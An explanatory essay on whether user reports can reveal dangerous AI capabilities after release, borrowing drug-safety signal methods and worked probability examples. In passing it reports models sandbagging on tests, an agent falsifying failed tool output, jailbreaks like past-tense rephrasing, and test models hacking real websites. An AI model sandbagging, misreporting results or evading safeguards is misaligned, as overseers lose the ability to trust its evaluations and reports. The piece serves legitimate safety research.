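# User reports as a way to detect dangerous AI capabilities after release

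## What user reports are and what they are meant to detect

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could do severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems. After release, users keep discovering what a model can do, and some of them write about it in forum threads, on social media or in bug reports. A user report is an unprompted account of something an AI model did or helped someone do, either made public or sent to an agency or the model's developer (the company or group that trained and released it). These reports might reveal dangerous capabilities that the tests before release missed.

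Developers already give user reports some weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety plans, quotes one plan that treats past deployments as reassuring if user reports and monitoring "show no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". The review scores the same plan 10% on how it would take in novel risks that emerge after release. The plan therefore counts a lack of worrying reports in the model's favour but makes little provision for reports of problems.

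### Terms

A programmer might post on a forum that an AI coding agent (a model running inside software that lets it read files and execute commands) found an unpublished flaw while working on a file server program. The programmer might add that the agent then wrote a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take over the machine. Security researchers call a flaw unknown to the software's maker a zero-day. The post is a user report whether or not its claims are true.

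The post alleges a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if someone used or misused it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions matter here because the programmer can vouch only that the model did this once, with that agent software and with however much help the programmer gave it.

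Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. If the programmer asked for an exploit, the post is evidence about capability alone. If the programmer asked for a crash to be fixed and the agent went on to attack a live server, the post is also evidence about propensity, and the developer has a different problem to solve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. A model may also be able to write an exploit but never do so in ordinary use, because nobody has asked it to.

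Neither term requires that anything bad has happened, which separates a capability report from an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" mainly by actual harm. The public AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm". A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, though Sidhu and colleagues list the exact border between incident and near miss as an open problem.

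If a criminal uses the file server exploit to lock a hospital's records, that is an incident. If the agent launches it at a live server by mistake and a firewall blocks it, that is a near miss. If the programmer tries it on a spare laptop and writes a post about it, that is neither under most of these definitions, although the model's ability is the same in all three cases. Channels that rely on harm to prompt a report will therefore tend to detect a new capability late. Some proposals to collect users' experiences more systematically have the same limitation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), for example, describes a mechanism for people who believe that a particular AI system has harmed them, and the programmer has suffered no harm.

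The last term, "signal", comes from drug safety. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects doctors' and patients' accounts of side effects and has to decide which to pursue. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* defines a signal as information suggesting a new link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that someone judges likely enough "to justify verificatory action". For AI, a signal is information that suggests a new or changed risk and justifies investigation, but does not establish the risk. A user report is not yet a signal under this definition, and one without detail, such as a post that reads "this thing hacks servers now", may never become one.

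### Why tests before release are incomplete

A test result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute says the gain can match that from five to twenty times more training compute, and describes the work as "part science, part craft". A team that pasted the file server's code into a chat window and asked for flaws would have learned little about what the model could do as an agent with a debugger and a copy of the server to crash.

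*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models which fail without tools or supporting software often succeed once testers supply them. A claim about what a model can do therefore applies only to one test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability.

Nor does elicitation stop on release day. Other people build new software around the model, and the results change while the model stays the same. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) illustrates this with two medical advice systems that run on an identical model. One answers a question about drug interactions straight away. The other has software around it that makes the model ask about history, medicines and allergies first, and it holds back its recommendation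 until it has the answers. The paper writes deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training), S is the surrounding software, including prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context: who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees them. A test before release fixes S and C at whatever the testers chose. The paper's concern is alignment, but the formula fits capability just as well. A developer can test a model honestly in March and find the result out of date by June because someone has written a better agent.

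Computing power at run time has a similar effect, and here there are good measurements. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. They counted budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One benchmark consisted of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which the model must get past a system's defences to retrieve a hidden string. With up to 50 million tokens per attempt, all ten models tested on it were still improving when the budget ran out. The criterion for "still improving" was a growth rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget:

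g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate in percent at a given budget. On a second cyber test, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

More computing helps only on some tasks. Raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on one set of software engineering tasks, while going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on a set of hard mathematics problems. Cyber skill seems to be one of the abilities that a small-budget test understates. However, each model in the cyber runs was told when it had succeeded, which is help that many real tasks do not offer. Hacking often does offer it, since someone attacking a private copy of the file server finds out at once whether the exploit works. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models score higher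 at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may understate capability more with each generation.

Users also make far more attempts than testers can. Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Suppose an agent succeeds at some attack once in 10,000 attempts. The capture-the-flag suite runs each of its 71 tasks five times, for a total of 355 runs per model, and that many attempts would have a chance of 1 − 0.9999³⁵⁵, or about 3.5%, of producing even one success. A million attempts by users would produce about a hundred. This calculation probably underestimates how much users would find, because they also vary what they try, using software and phrasings that testers didn't. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training,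 and users could easily discover that by accident.

The same review reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model sandbags, better prompts and bigger budgets may not reveal its full ability, but ordinary use might. Models also sometimes score too high because they saw the questions in training or found a shortcut through a multiple-choice format, but user reports matter most when tests underestimate a model's ability.

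### Three sources of evidence after release

After a model is released, a developer or regulator can learn about its abilities from repeated testing, the developer's usage logs and user reports.

Testers can rerun the same tasks on any model they have access to whenever better agent software appears. They control the conditions and know how many attempts each success took. But they only test for what someone has thought of. A test suite without file servers would not have revealed the programmer's exploit.

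Usage logs record what people ask for, including people who would never post about it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers use filters to screen requests and answers in real time, slower classifiers to re-examine whatever the filters flag, and offline monitors to periodically review logs in bulk for failures that the filters cannot catch. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that some developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the file server case, the developer might hold the entire session, along with every similar attempt that failed. But the session could easily pass for routine debugging, and it would not show what the programmer did with the exploit afterwards. The number of alerts is also a problem, because people have to check them.

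When people use a model through another company's product, that company receives the usage data. The host, which runs the model on its servers, also processes the data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that users and product makers often expect privacy from the host. Hosts might still analyse the data anonymously for safety.

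The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no logs of what other people do with their copies. Stein and colleagues point out that when a cloud company hosts such a model, the host still receives usage data. When people run it on their own hardware, the data is scattered across many small operators and is hard for anyone to collect. This matters because Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. For a model run on private hardware, a forum post may be the only evidence from real use that reaches the developer. By then it is too late to withdraw the model, because copies are already in circulation, but there may still be time to patch the file server.

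User reports can include details that logs lack, such as which agent software a programmer had set up, what they tried first, and whether an exploit worked on a real machine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) groups user feedback channels and flaw reports with activity logs, as data on how people use applications. But log entries are recorded automatically, while a report exists only if a user notices something, understands that it is unusual, and has some reason to report it.

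Some evidence suggests that people catch problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. That figure can't be applied to dangerous capabilities, because customers notice when a service they depend on fails, but many users would not recognise a zero-day exploit if they saw an agent write one.

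### Waiting, looking and confirming

Relying on user reports is passive surveillance, in which the developer or regulator waits for users to send or post accounts. Active surveillance means deliberately testing or sampling, for instance by checking 10,000 randomly chosen coding sessions each month for exploits. Some methods fall in between, such as searching millions of forum posts for signs of hacking. The researcher is looking actively, but can find only what users chose to write about unprompted.

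Both kinds of surveillance produce signals that someone then has to check. *GVP Module IX*, EMA's guidance on handling signals about medicines, separates detection from validation and confirmation, which are followed by further analysis and a recommendation for action. For the forum post, detection means that someone at the developer reads it and judges it worth investigating. Confirmation takes more work. An investigator can establish that the flaw is real by running the exploit against the stated version of the file server, but must separately check whether the model found it. That check requires the record of the session and preferably a second run in which the agent finds the flaw again without the programmer's hints.

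Drug regulators have written rules for each of these steps, but AI has nothing comparable so far. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that there are no validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release, and no agreement on how to analyse incident data or compare it over time.

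## What a report or its absence can prove

The programmer's post about the file server exploit can reach the developer or a regulator only if several things happen. Somebody has to try the task, with software and prompts good enough for the model to succeed. The model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters that screen its answers, have to let the attempt through. The user then has to notice that the result is unusual and choose to post about it. Finally, someone at the developer or regulator has to find the post.

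### The chain as a product of probabilities

The chance that any one user produces a report that the developer finds is

q = t × s × n × r × f

where t is the chance that the user makes an adequate attempt, s that the safeguards let it through, n that the user notices, r that the user reports it and f that the developer finds the report. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. With N users who act independently, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

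An invented example shows how few reports may reach a developer. Suppose a model with a million users can write working exploits for file servers. One user in 10,000, or 100 people, makes an adequate attempt to get one. The safeguards let 30 of them through, 15 notice what the model has done, and 3 post about it. The developer has a 30% chance of finding any one post, so it finds 0.9 posts on average and has about a 59% chance of finding at least one. If the people who notice are ten times less likely to post, that chance falls to about 9%, although the model is just as capable.

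Veterinary researchers use a similar calculation to estimate how well a country would detect an animal disease from farmers' reports. Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008), in *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, modelled the detection of brucellosis, an infection that makes sheep and goats abort. They put the chance that a Swiss farmer would call a vet at about 20%, the chance that the vet would take a sample at 50%, and the chance that the test would detect the infection at 95%, which multiply to 9.5% for a large infected flock. For Bosnia and Herzegovina, they assumed 50% for the farmer and 65% for the vet, which gives about 31%. The estimates differ because awareness differs. Switzerland had reported no case since 1985, while Bosnia had regular outbreaks. These inputs are expert guesses and don't describe AI users, but AI users are probably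 also less likely to report something they don't expect to see.

The model also assumed that a farmer would ignore a single abortion. Infected flocks of fewer than 20 animals never had two abortions, so their chance of being detected was zero in both countries. About 81% of Swiss flocks were that small. Adding more small flocks would not have made detection more likely. Similarly, a million extra users do not make a report more likely if none attempts the task or if the same filter blocks them all. The formula for N users also overstates the chance of a report when many users share a reason not to report.

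### Where the chain breaks for different users

Criminals have reasons to try attacks and can often recognise a success, but they are unlikely to report it publicly, because a post would alert their victims and might lead the police to them. They do talk to one another, however. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examined a fraud forum on the dark web and sorted its contents by stage of the crime. Most of the discussion of AI concerned capability, while the last two stages, execution and extraction, contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. This count could mean that fraudsters seldom use AI to carry out a fraud, or that they seldom write about it when they do.

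Other forum research suggests that criminals' posts are better evidence of what they want than of what works. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 160 threads, most of which were about attempts to adopt mainstream AI tools or to jailbreak them (get around their safeguards).

When criminals do share a success, they may do so where developers can't find it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays outside firms to search the deep and dark web for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that the searchers found no universal jailbreaks (ones that work across a whole field of forbidden questions) in private spaces. It adds that there may have been none, or that the searchers may never have got into the right spaces.

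Bug hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software makers, have good reason to report a flaw without saying how they found it. If a hunter works out how to make an AI agent find flaws reliably, every competitor who learns the technique reduces the hunter's income from it. The software maker then receives an accurate bug report that does not mention AI, and the model's developer receives nothing. The hunter may write about the technique once others have caught up, but by then it is too late for an early warning.

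Few casual users attempt anything dangerous, and those who stumble on a dangerous ability may not recognise it. Familiarity may also make the danger harder to notice. *All the Pieces Matter!* found that posts about AI drew more engagement than other posts at a stage of fraud where AI was rarely mentioned, but not at the stage where it was common. A programmer who has watched an agent fix hundreds of bugs might likewise see a working exploit as one more good result. Even users who notice a problem may not report it, just as doctors and patients don't report most side effects of medicines.

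Professionals bound to secrecy often notice dangerous capabilities and can judge what they have seen, but they can't publish it. A security tester who works under contract usually owes the client confidentiality. Through its bug bounty programme, Anthropic pays hackers to get past its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements. They can report their findings to Anthropic, but can't post them on a forum where a regulator or a rival developer might read them.

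Anthropic switches the same filters off for certain approved customers, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and users on classified US government networks. These users are likely to get answers that the safeguards would otherwise block, but they are also among the least able to speak publicly, so the chance of a public report is close to zero.

### Exaggerated and false reports

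People can also report a capability that the model lacks. They may want attention, since a post about an AI that hacked a server will attract more readers than a post about one that tried and gave up. They may also want money, and a bounty rewards people for submitting doubtful findings if submitting takes little effort and somebody else has to do the checking. Language models have made submitting even easier, as the maintainers of curl, a widely used file transfer tool, found when they received poor AI-written reports. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but it first runs an automated check on whether the answers the hacker obtained are informative.

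Companies have commercial reasons to overstate what their AI can do. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate their AI capabilities to investors, consumers and regulators. A security firm that sells an AI product benefits if readers believe the product found a serious flaw without help. Sellers in the criminal market have the same incentive. The 160-thread analysis found very little successful adoption of custom "Dark AI" products, so an advertisement for one is weak evidence that it works.

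Screenshots deserve little weight without further records. Anyone can edit the text of a chat in a web browser and take a screenshot of the result. Cropping is harder to challenge because everything left in the picture is real. The programmer's screenshot might show the agent reporting the flaw but omit an earlier message that named the faulty function, or the 200 sessions in which the agent found nothing.

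Human skill can look like model capability even when nobody intends to mislead. An expert who tells the agent which of 4,000 files to read and rejects three wrong theories along the way has done much of the work, perhaps without thinking of it as help. A novice who copies the prompt might fail on a different server.

The agent can also mislead its user. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.6 model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed during difficult tasks. If an agent invents the output of an exploit that never ran, the programmer may sincerely report a success that did not happen. Running the exploit would reveal the error, which a check of the programmer's honesty would miss.

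Finally, somebody might submit false reports in bulk to hide a real one or to exhaust the people who read them. This would now take little effort, because a model can write hundreds of plausible accounts with different details. Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad or ambiguous reporting requirements may also swamp a system with low-quality data, or discourage people from taking part.

### Four claims that one report can combine

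Readers of the file server post might conclude that the model is dangerous, that it has made hacking easier, that its safeguards are broken and that servers are under attack. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | In the file server case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | The agent found the flaw and wrote the exploit | The full session record, and a repeat run without hints |
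| The model adds to what people could already do | The programmer could not have done this as well or as fast with other tools | A comparison with similar people who work without the model |
| A safeguard failed | The developer intended the model to refuse this request | The exact request and the developer's rules |
| Harm occurred | Someone used the exploit on another person's server | Records from the server's owner |

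User reports are weakest as evidence of uplift, or what the model adds. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of attacks. A single post describes only what happened with AI, so it lacks the comparison this definition requires. A programmer may believe that a task would have taken a month without AI, but a specialist with ordinary bug-finding software might have needed an afternoon.

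A controlled trial can supply the missing comparison between people with and without the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes one in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Despite this large uplift, all the participants made critical errors, so none produced a workable plan.

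Users can more easily demonstrate a safeguard failure, but it may have little to do with capability. Anthropic's limited testing suggests that most jailbreaks against its filters make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse. A screenshot of a forbidden answer may therefore prove that the filter failed even if the answer is useless. The programmer's exploit, on the other hand, demonstrates a dangerous capability without any safeguard failure if the developer allows people to look for flaws in their own software.

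### Updating on a report or on silence

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its model can write working exploits for file servers. If it can, there is a 60% chance that a credible report, meaning one detailed enough to survive a first check, will appear within six months. If it can't, exaggeration or error will produce such a report with a probability of 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the estimate after a report:

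(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 75%

If six months pass without one, the estimate becomes

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

The report justifies an urgent investigation, but there is still a one in four chance that the capability doesn't exist. If there is no report, the original estimate halves, which is useful but far from enough to rule the capability out.

Suppose that most users who discover the capability hide it, so that the chance of a credible report is 10% instead of 60%. If no report arrives, the estimate stays almost unchanged, at about 19%. A report raises it to only 33%, because genuine reports are rarer while false ones are as common as before. To reach a high estimate again, the developer needs evidence that a fake or mistaken report would be unlikely to include, such as a session record that matches the developer's own logs.

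A large user base creates a similar problem. If one user in a million posts a convincing but false report, a model with a million users has a 63% chance of getting at least one. With the other numbers unchanged, the first report would raise the estimate from 20% to only about 25%. More users make silence more informative if they try the task and feel free to talk, but they also make a false report more likely.

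The number of reports can also be misleading. In the original example, a second report from an unconnected group with the same error rates would raise the estimate from 75% to 97%, but fifty posts that repeat the first programmer's screenshot would leave it at 75%.

### "Millions use it and nobody has reported this"

Developers rely on versions of this argument, though mainly for propensity. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that people had used its earlier models so widely that it would probably have seen warning signs if those models had consistently pursued goals of their own. It treated the lack of such signs as evidence that its training methods tend to produce safe models, and extended this conclusion to Claude Opus 4.6 because that model was similar to its predecessor. The argument did not depend on user reports alone, since Anthropic also used tests, its own observations of how people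 used the models, and other evidence.

According to the same document, the argument holds only if the earlier model resembles the new one in training and is not dramatically less capable. Anthropic also concedes that a model might in principle avoid any behaviour that could expose it, even over many months of public use. The chance that a user notices anything would then be close to zero, so more users would make hardly any difference.

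Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave less weight to the record of earlier models when assessing Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, because the jump in capability was larger than before. Only a limited group of outside customers had access to Mythos Preview, so there was also no long period of general use to draw on.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, applied the argument to capabilities as well. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". METR also objected that Anthropic had provided little evidence of an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities and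 had relied mainly on a small survey of employees, so the lack of alarming public reports partly made up for missing test evidence.

That seems reasonable for abilities that people can demonstrate within a few weeks, but much less so for sabotage, which a capable model would conceal, or for skills that depend on agent software nobody has written yet. METR also thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the newer one. The pressure to rely on experience after release may still grow. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI research ability no longer show gains.

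Jailbreaks provide a partial check on the argument, because Anthropic could compare what the public knew with what it learned privately. Between May 2025 and February 2026, it became aware of no publicly known universal jailbreak against its filters. In the same period, its bounty hunters and outside testers found jailbreaks, some of which took longer to fix than the company had hoped. The absence of public reports therefore didn't show that the filters were sound, partly because the bounty hunters had agreed not to talk. But Anthropic was mainly concerned with jailbreaks that anyone could find through an internet search, and the absence of public reports is strong evidence against those, because if a search turns up nothing, an attacker who searches will probably find nothing either.

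A lack of reports can also mean that nobody has looked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic failed to notice that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents happened in tests rather than public use, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. If a developer can miss an attack in its own records, a lack of complaints from users who see only their own sessions should not reassure it much.

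An absence of reports is most likely to mean that a model lacks an ability if many people try to use that ability, safeguards permit it, anyone can recognise it and users enjoy showing it to others. If millions of people had used a chatbot for a year and nobody had posted a game in which it beat a strong chess player, it probably couldn't beat one.

An absence of reports is moderate evidence that a model cannot find flaws in popular open-source software. Many skilled people look for these flaws and have reasons to publish them, but they may not mention the model. An absence of reports is weak evidence that a model cannot attack live networks, because honest users rarely try this without permission and criminals rarely describe their successes in public. It is also weak evidence that a model lacks abilities that need token budgets as large as those McFadyen and colleagues tested, because few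 users are likely to spend that much on one problem.

A lack of user reports is weakest as evidence of safety when the danger is biological weapons. Very few people try to make them, filters block many of the relevant questions, and those who get answers have strong reasons not to report them. Anthropic writes that rare catastrophes of this kind give little early warning, so it favours prevention over learning from events.

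Even a justified conclusion from silence goes out of date. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes how veterinary researchers use the quality of surveillance to calculate the probability that a country is free of an infection, then adjust that probability for the chance that the infection has arrived since. Similarly, new agent software can give a model an ability it previously lacked. In the invented example, six quiet months reduced the estimate from 20% to about 10%. If a new agent then has a 10% chance of adding the ability, the estimate goes back up to about 19%.

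## What drug-safety reporting has shown

The calculations about the file server exploit used invented reporting rates, but real rates are available for medicine. Drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects since the 1960s. In this method, which regulators call spontaneous reporting, a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused a problem tells the manufacturer or the regulator without being asked. Researchers have measured how many side effects go unreported, how publicity changes the number of reports and whether social media posts add anything.

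### From a complaint to a warning

EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) lists four things a report must contain before a company can submit it to a regulator: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect medicine, and at least one suspected reaction or other notable event such as an overdose. If any of these is missing, the company must try to obtain it. The reporter does not have to say that the medicine caused the event, because the guideline counts any unprompted report of an event as a suspected reaction.

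A user report about AI would meet a similar standard if it came from someone the developer could contact, gave the model and version, described what the model did, and identified the session in which it happened. Many forum posts would not meet this standard. An anonymous post about "the new model" hacking a server, for example, only describes what the model did.

The company must send the most urgent reports within 15 calendar days. Local rules determine which reports qualify, for example by whether the reaction is serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if it kills or disables the patient, endangers their life, puts them in hospital or causes a birth defect, or if a doctor judges that it might lead to one of these outcomes. But the guideline doesn't count a reaction as life-threatening merely because a more severe version might have killed the patient. An AI developer that copied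 this definition might classify the programmer's exploit as harmless because it ran only on a spare laptop.

A drug reaction is unexpected if the product label does not mention it or mentions only a milder form. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a label is the developer's published test results, so a user report would be unexpected if it described an ability beyond what those results show.

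Reports then go into large databases. On 11 March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved its drug reports from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) to the new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). FAERS had supplied the data for most American research on the subject. AEMS also replaces separate databases for vaccines and animal medicines, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, pools reports from many countries, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden searches it for signals. Britain's Yellow Card scheme takes reports from both professionals and patients.

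Staff have to code each report in standard terms before anyone can count it. The FDA uses the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), in which a "heart attack" becomes a "myocardial infarction". For AI, someone would have to decide whether "it got root on my server", "it wrote a working exploit" and "it broke into my storage box" describe the same kind of event.

The same case may also be reported several times, for instance by the patient, by the hospital and in a journal article. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) warns that some FAERS reports have extreme numbers of duplicates, which can inflate one signal or hide another. Experts have not agreed on the best way to merge duplicates, and every method misses some, so reviewers should also look for them by eye.

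Next, a statistical screen picks out combinations of drug and reaction that appear unusually often, and specialists read the reports behind each one. They check whether the reaction is new, usually by consulting the drug's label, and search the reports' free-text narratives for the patient's medical history, the timing of the reaction and other possible causes. The public FAERS files omit these narratives to protect patients' privacy, so outside researchers may have to request them under freedom of information law. Session records would serve the same purpose for AI and be similarly hard to share, since they may contain a company's private code.

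If the evidence supports a safety concern, the regulator can change the label, warn doctors or take the drug off the market. Spontaneous reports often start this process. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* cites an analysis by Tau and colleagues of 228 FDA safety communications about drugs. FAERS, the FDA's adverse event reporting system, was a source of the initial signal for 87 of them (38%), and randomised trials were a source for 81.

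*Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes how researchers at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre searched reports about children for unrecognised side effects. Three of the problems they identified were later added to product labels. Their ranking program, vigiRank, favours combinations of a drug and a side effect that people report disproportionately often. It also favours combinations with informative reports, because these make reviewers more likely to reach a conclusion. By the same logic, an AI developer might read five posts with session records before 500 posts without them.

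### Comparing shares of reports

The raw number of reports is a poor guide to a drug's risk, because popular drugs attract more reports of every kind. Regulators therefore use disproportionality, which compares the share of a product's reports that involve a given kind of event with the share for all other products. Suppose 30 of 2,000 reports about AI model A concern working exploits (1.5%), compared with 60 of 20,000 reports about all other models (0.3%).

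| | Reports of working exploits | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 30 | b = 1,970 | 2,000 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 19,940 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share for model A by the share for the other models:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 1.5% / 0.3% = 5

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if exploits made up the same share of reports for every model. With Yates's correction, a standard adjustment for small counts, the formula is

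χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where N is the total number of reports. The result here is about 61, so model A easily meets all three criteria. If the true shares were equal, a value of 4 or more would arise by chance slightly less than once in 20 comparisons.

Evans and colleagues tried the criteria on Yellow Card reports about 15 newly marketed drugs from 1996 to 1998, and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, another 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and the remaining 17%, or about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. The screen therefore reduced the database to a list that specialists could work through.

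Screening many combinations also produces false alarms. A database that tracked 50 AI models and 40 kinds of event would have 2,000 combinations, and about 90 of them would pass the chi-squared threshold by chance. The other two criteria would remove many of these. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not adequately address this problem.

Small counts are especially unreliable. Suppose model B has three reports of working exploits, when its share of the database would lead one to expect 0.1. That is 30 times the expected number, but one prankster could have written all three. Bayesian methods deal with this by shrinkage: they start from the assumption that the reporting is ordinary and let the data pull the estimate away from it, so a handful of reports moves it only part of the way. One such measure, the information component (IC), is the base-2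 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count:

IC = log₂ [a(a + b + c + d) / ((a + b)(a + c))]

A common version adds one half to both counts before dividing. This lowers model B's ratio from 30 to about 5.8. Model A has 30 reports observed and about 8.2 expected, so its ratio falls only from 3.7 to 3.5. Model A's ratio starts below its PRR of 5 because the expected count includes the model's own reports. Analysts usually also require the lower end of the 95% interval around the IC to be above zero, which removes more of the signals based on two or three reports.

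### Why the ratio does not measure risk

Suppose people used model A for 10 million coding sessions and the other models for 20 million in total, and both groups sent three exploit reports per million sessions. The PRR is still 5 because model A's users sent fewer reports about everything else, 197 per million sessions compared with 997 for users of the other models.

The PRR can also fall when neither the model nor the exploits have changed. If an outage prompts 8,000 complaints about model A, exploits drop from 1.5% to 0.3% of its reports and the PRR drops to 1. The signal disappears even though all 30 exploit reports are still in the database.

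For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to rank drugs by safety or to estimate how common a reaction is. Comparisons with proper studies of risk have found only weak to moderate correlations, and those were for a restricted set of reactions. They also warn that a lack of disproportionate reporting does not show that a drug is safe. In a sample of 100 published analyses, many ignored such limits by overstating the evidence that a drug caused a reaction or turning the results into advice for doctors.

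For AI capabilities, the ratio is even further from what a developer needs to know. A doctor cares how often a drug causes a reaction, because risks of one in a hundred and one in a million lead to different prescriptions. Whether a model can write a working exploit is closer to a yes or no question, and a single confirmed session can answer it for that model and agent software. Disproportionality might help a regulator decide which group of reports to read first, but it would be a mistake to leave one detailed and alarming report unread until two more arrive to meet the minimum of three.

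### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared side effects that researchers detected through intensive data collection with those that reached a reporting system. In the median study, the reporting system had missed 94% of the side effects researchers detected. The middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%, which makes it hard to estimate the number of reactions from the number of reports. Within that range, 100 reports could correspond to anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions.

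Serious reactions were under-reported only somewhat less than reactions overall. In five studies of general practice, the median rate of under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was still 95%. In nineteen studies of serious reactions caused by particular drugs, it was 85%.

In the invented file server example, 30 people got a working exploit past the safeguards and three of them (10%) posted about it. The median reporting rate in medicine is 6%, even though doctors have medical training, a form to fill in and an agency to send it to. AI users might report more often, since an exploit is more interesting to talk about than a rash. But the medical studies measure only how often a reaction is reported once it has happened. They have no equivalent of the earlier step in which an AI user has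 to attempt something, because patients get side effects without attempting anything.

*An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* attributes under-reporting in Yellow Card data to lack of awareness, lack of time, and the belief that an event was minor or unrelated to the drug. According to the paper, health professionals are also more likely to report severe or unexpected reactions than well-known ones. That bias is partly useful for a warning system, because new reactions matter most, but it becomes a problem when a familiar reaction grows more frequent or severe.

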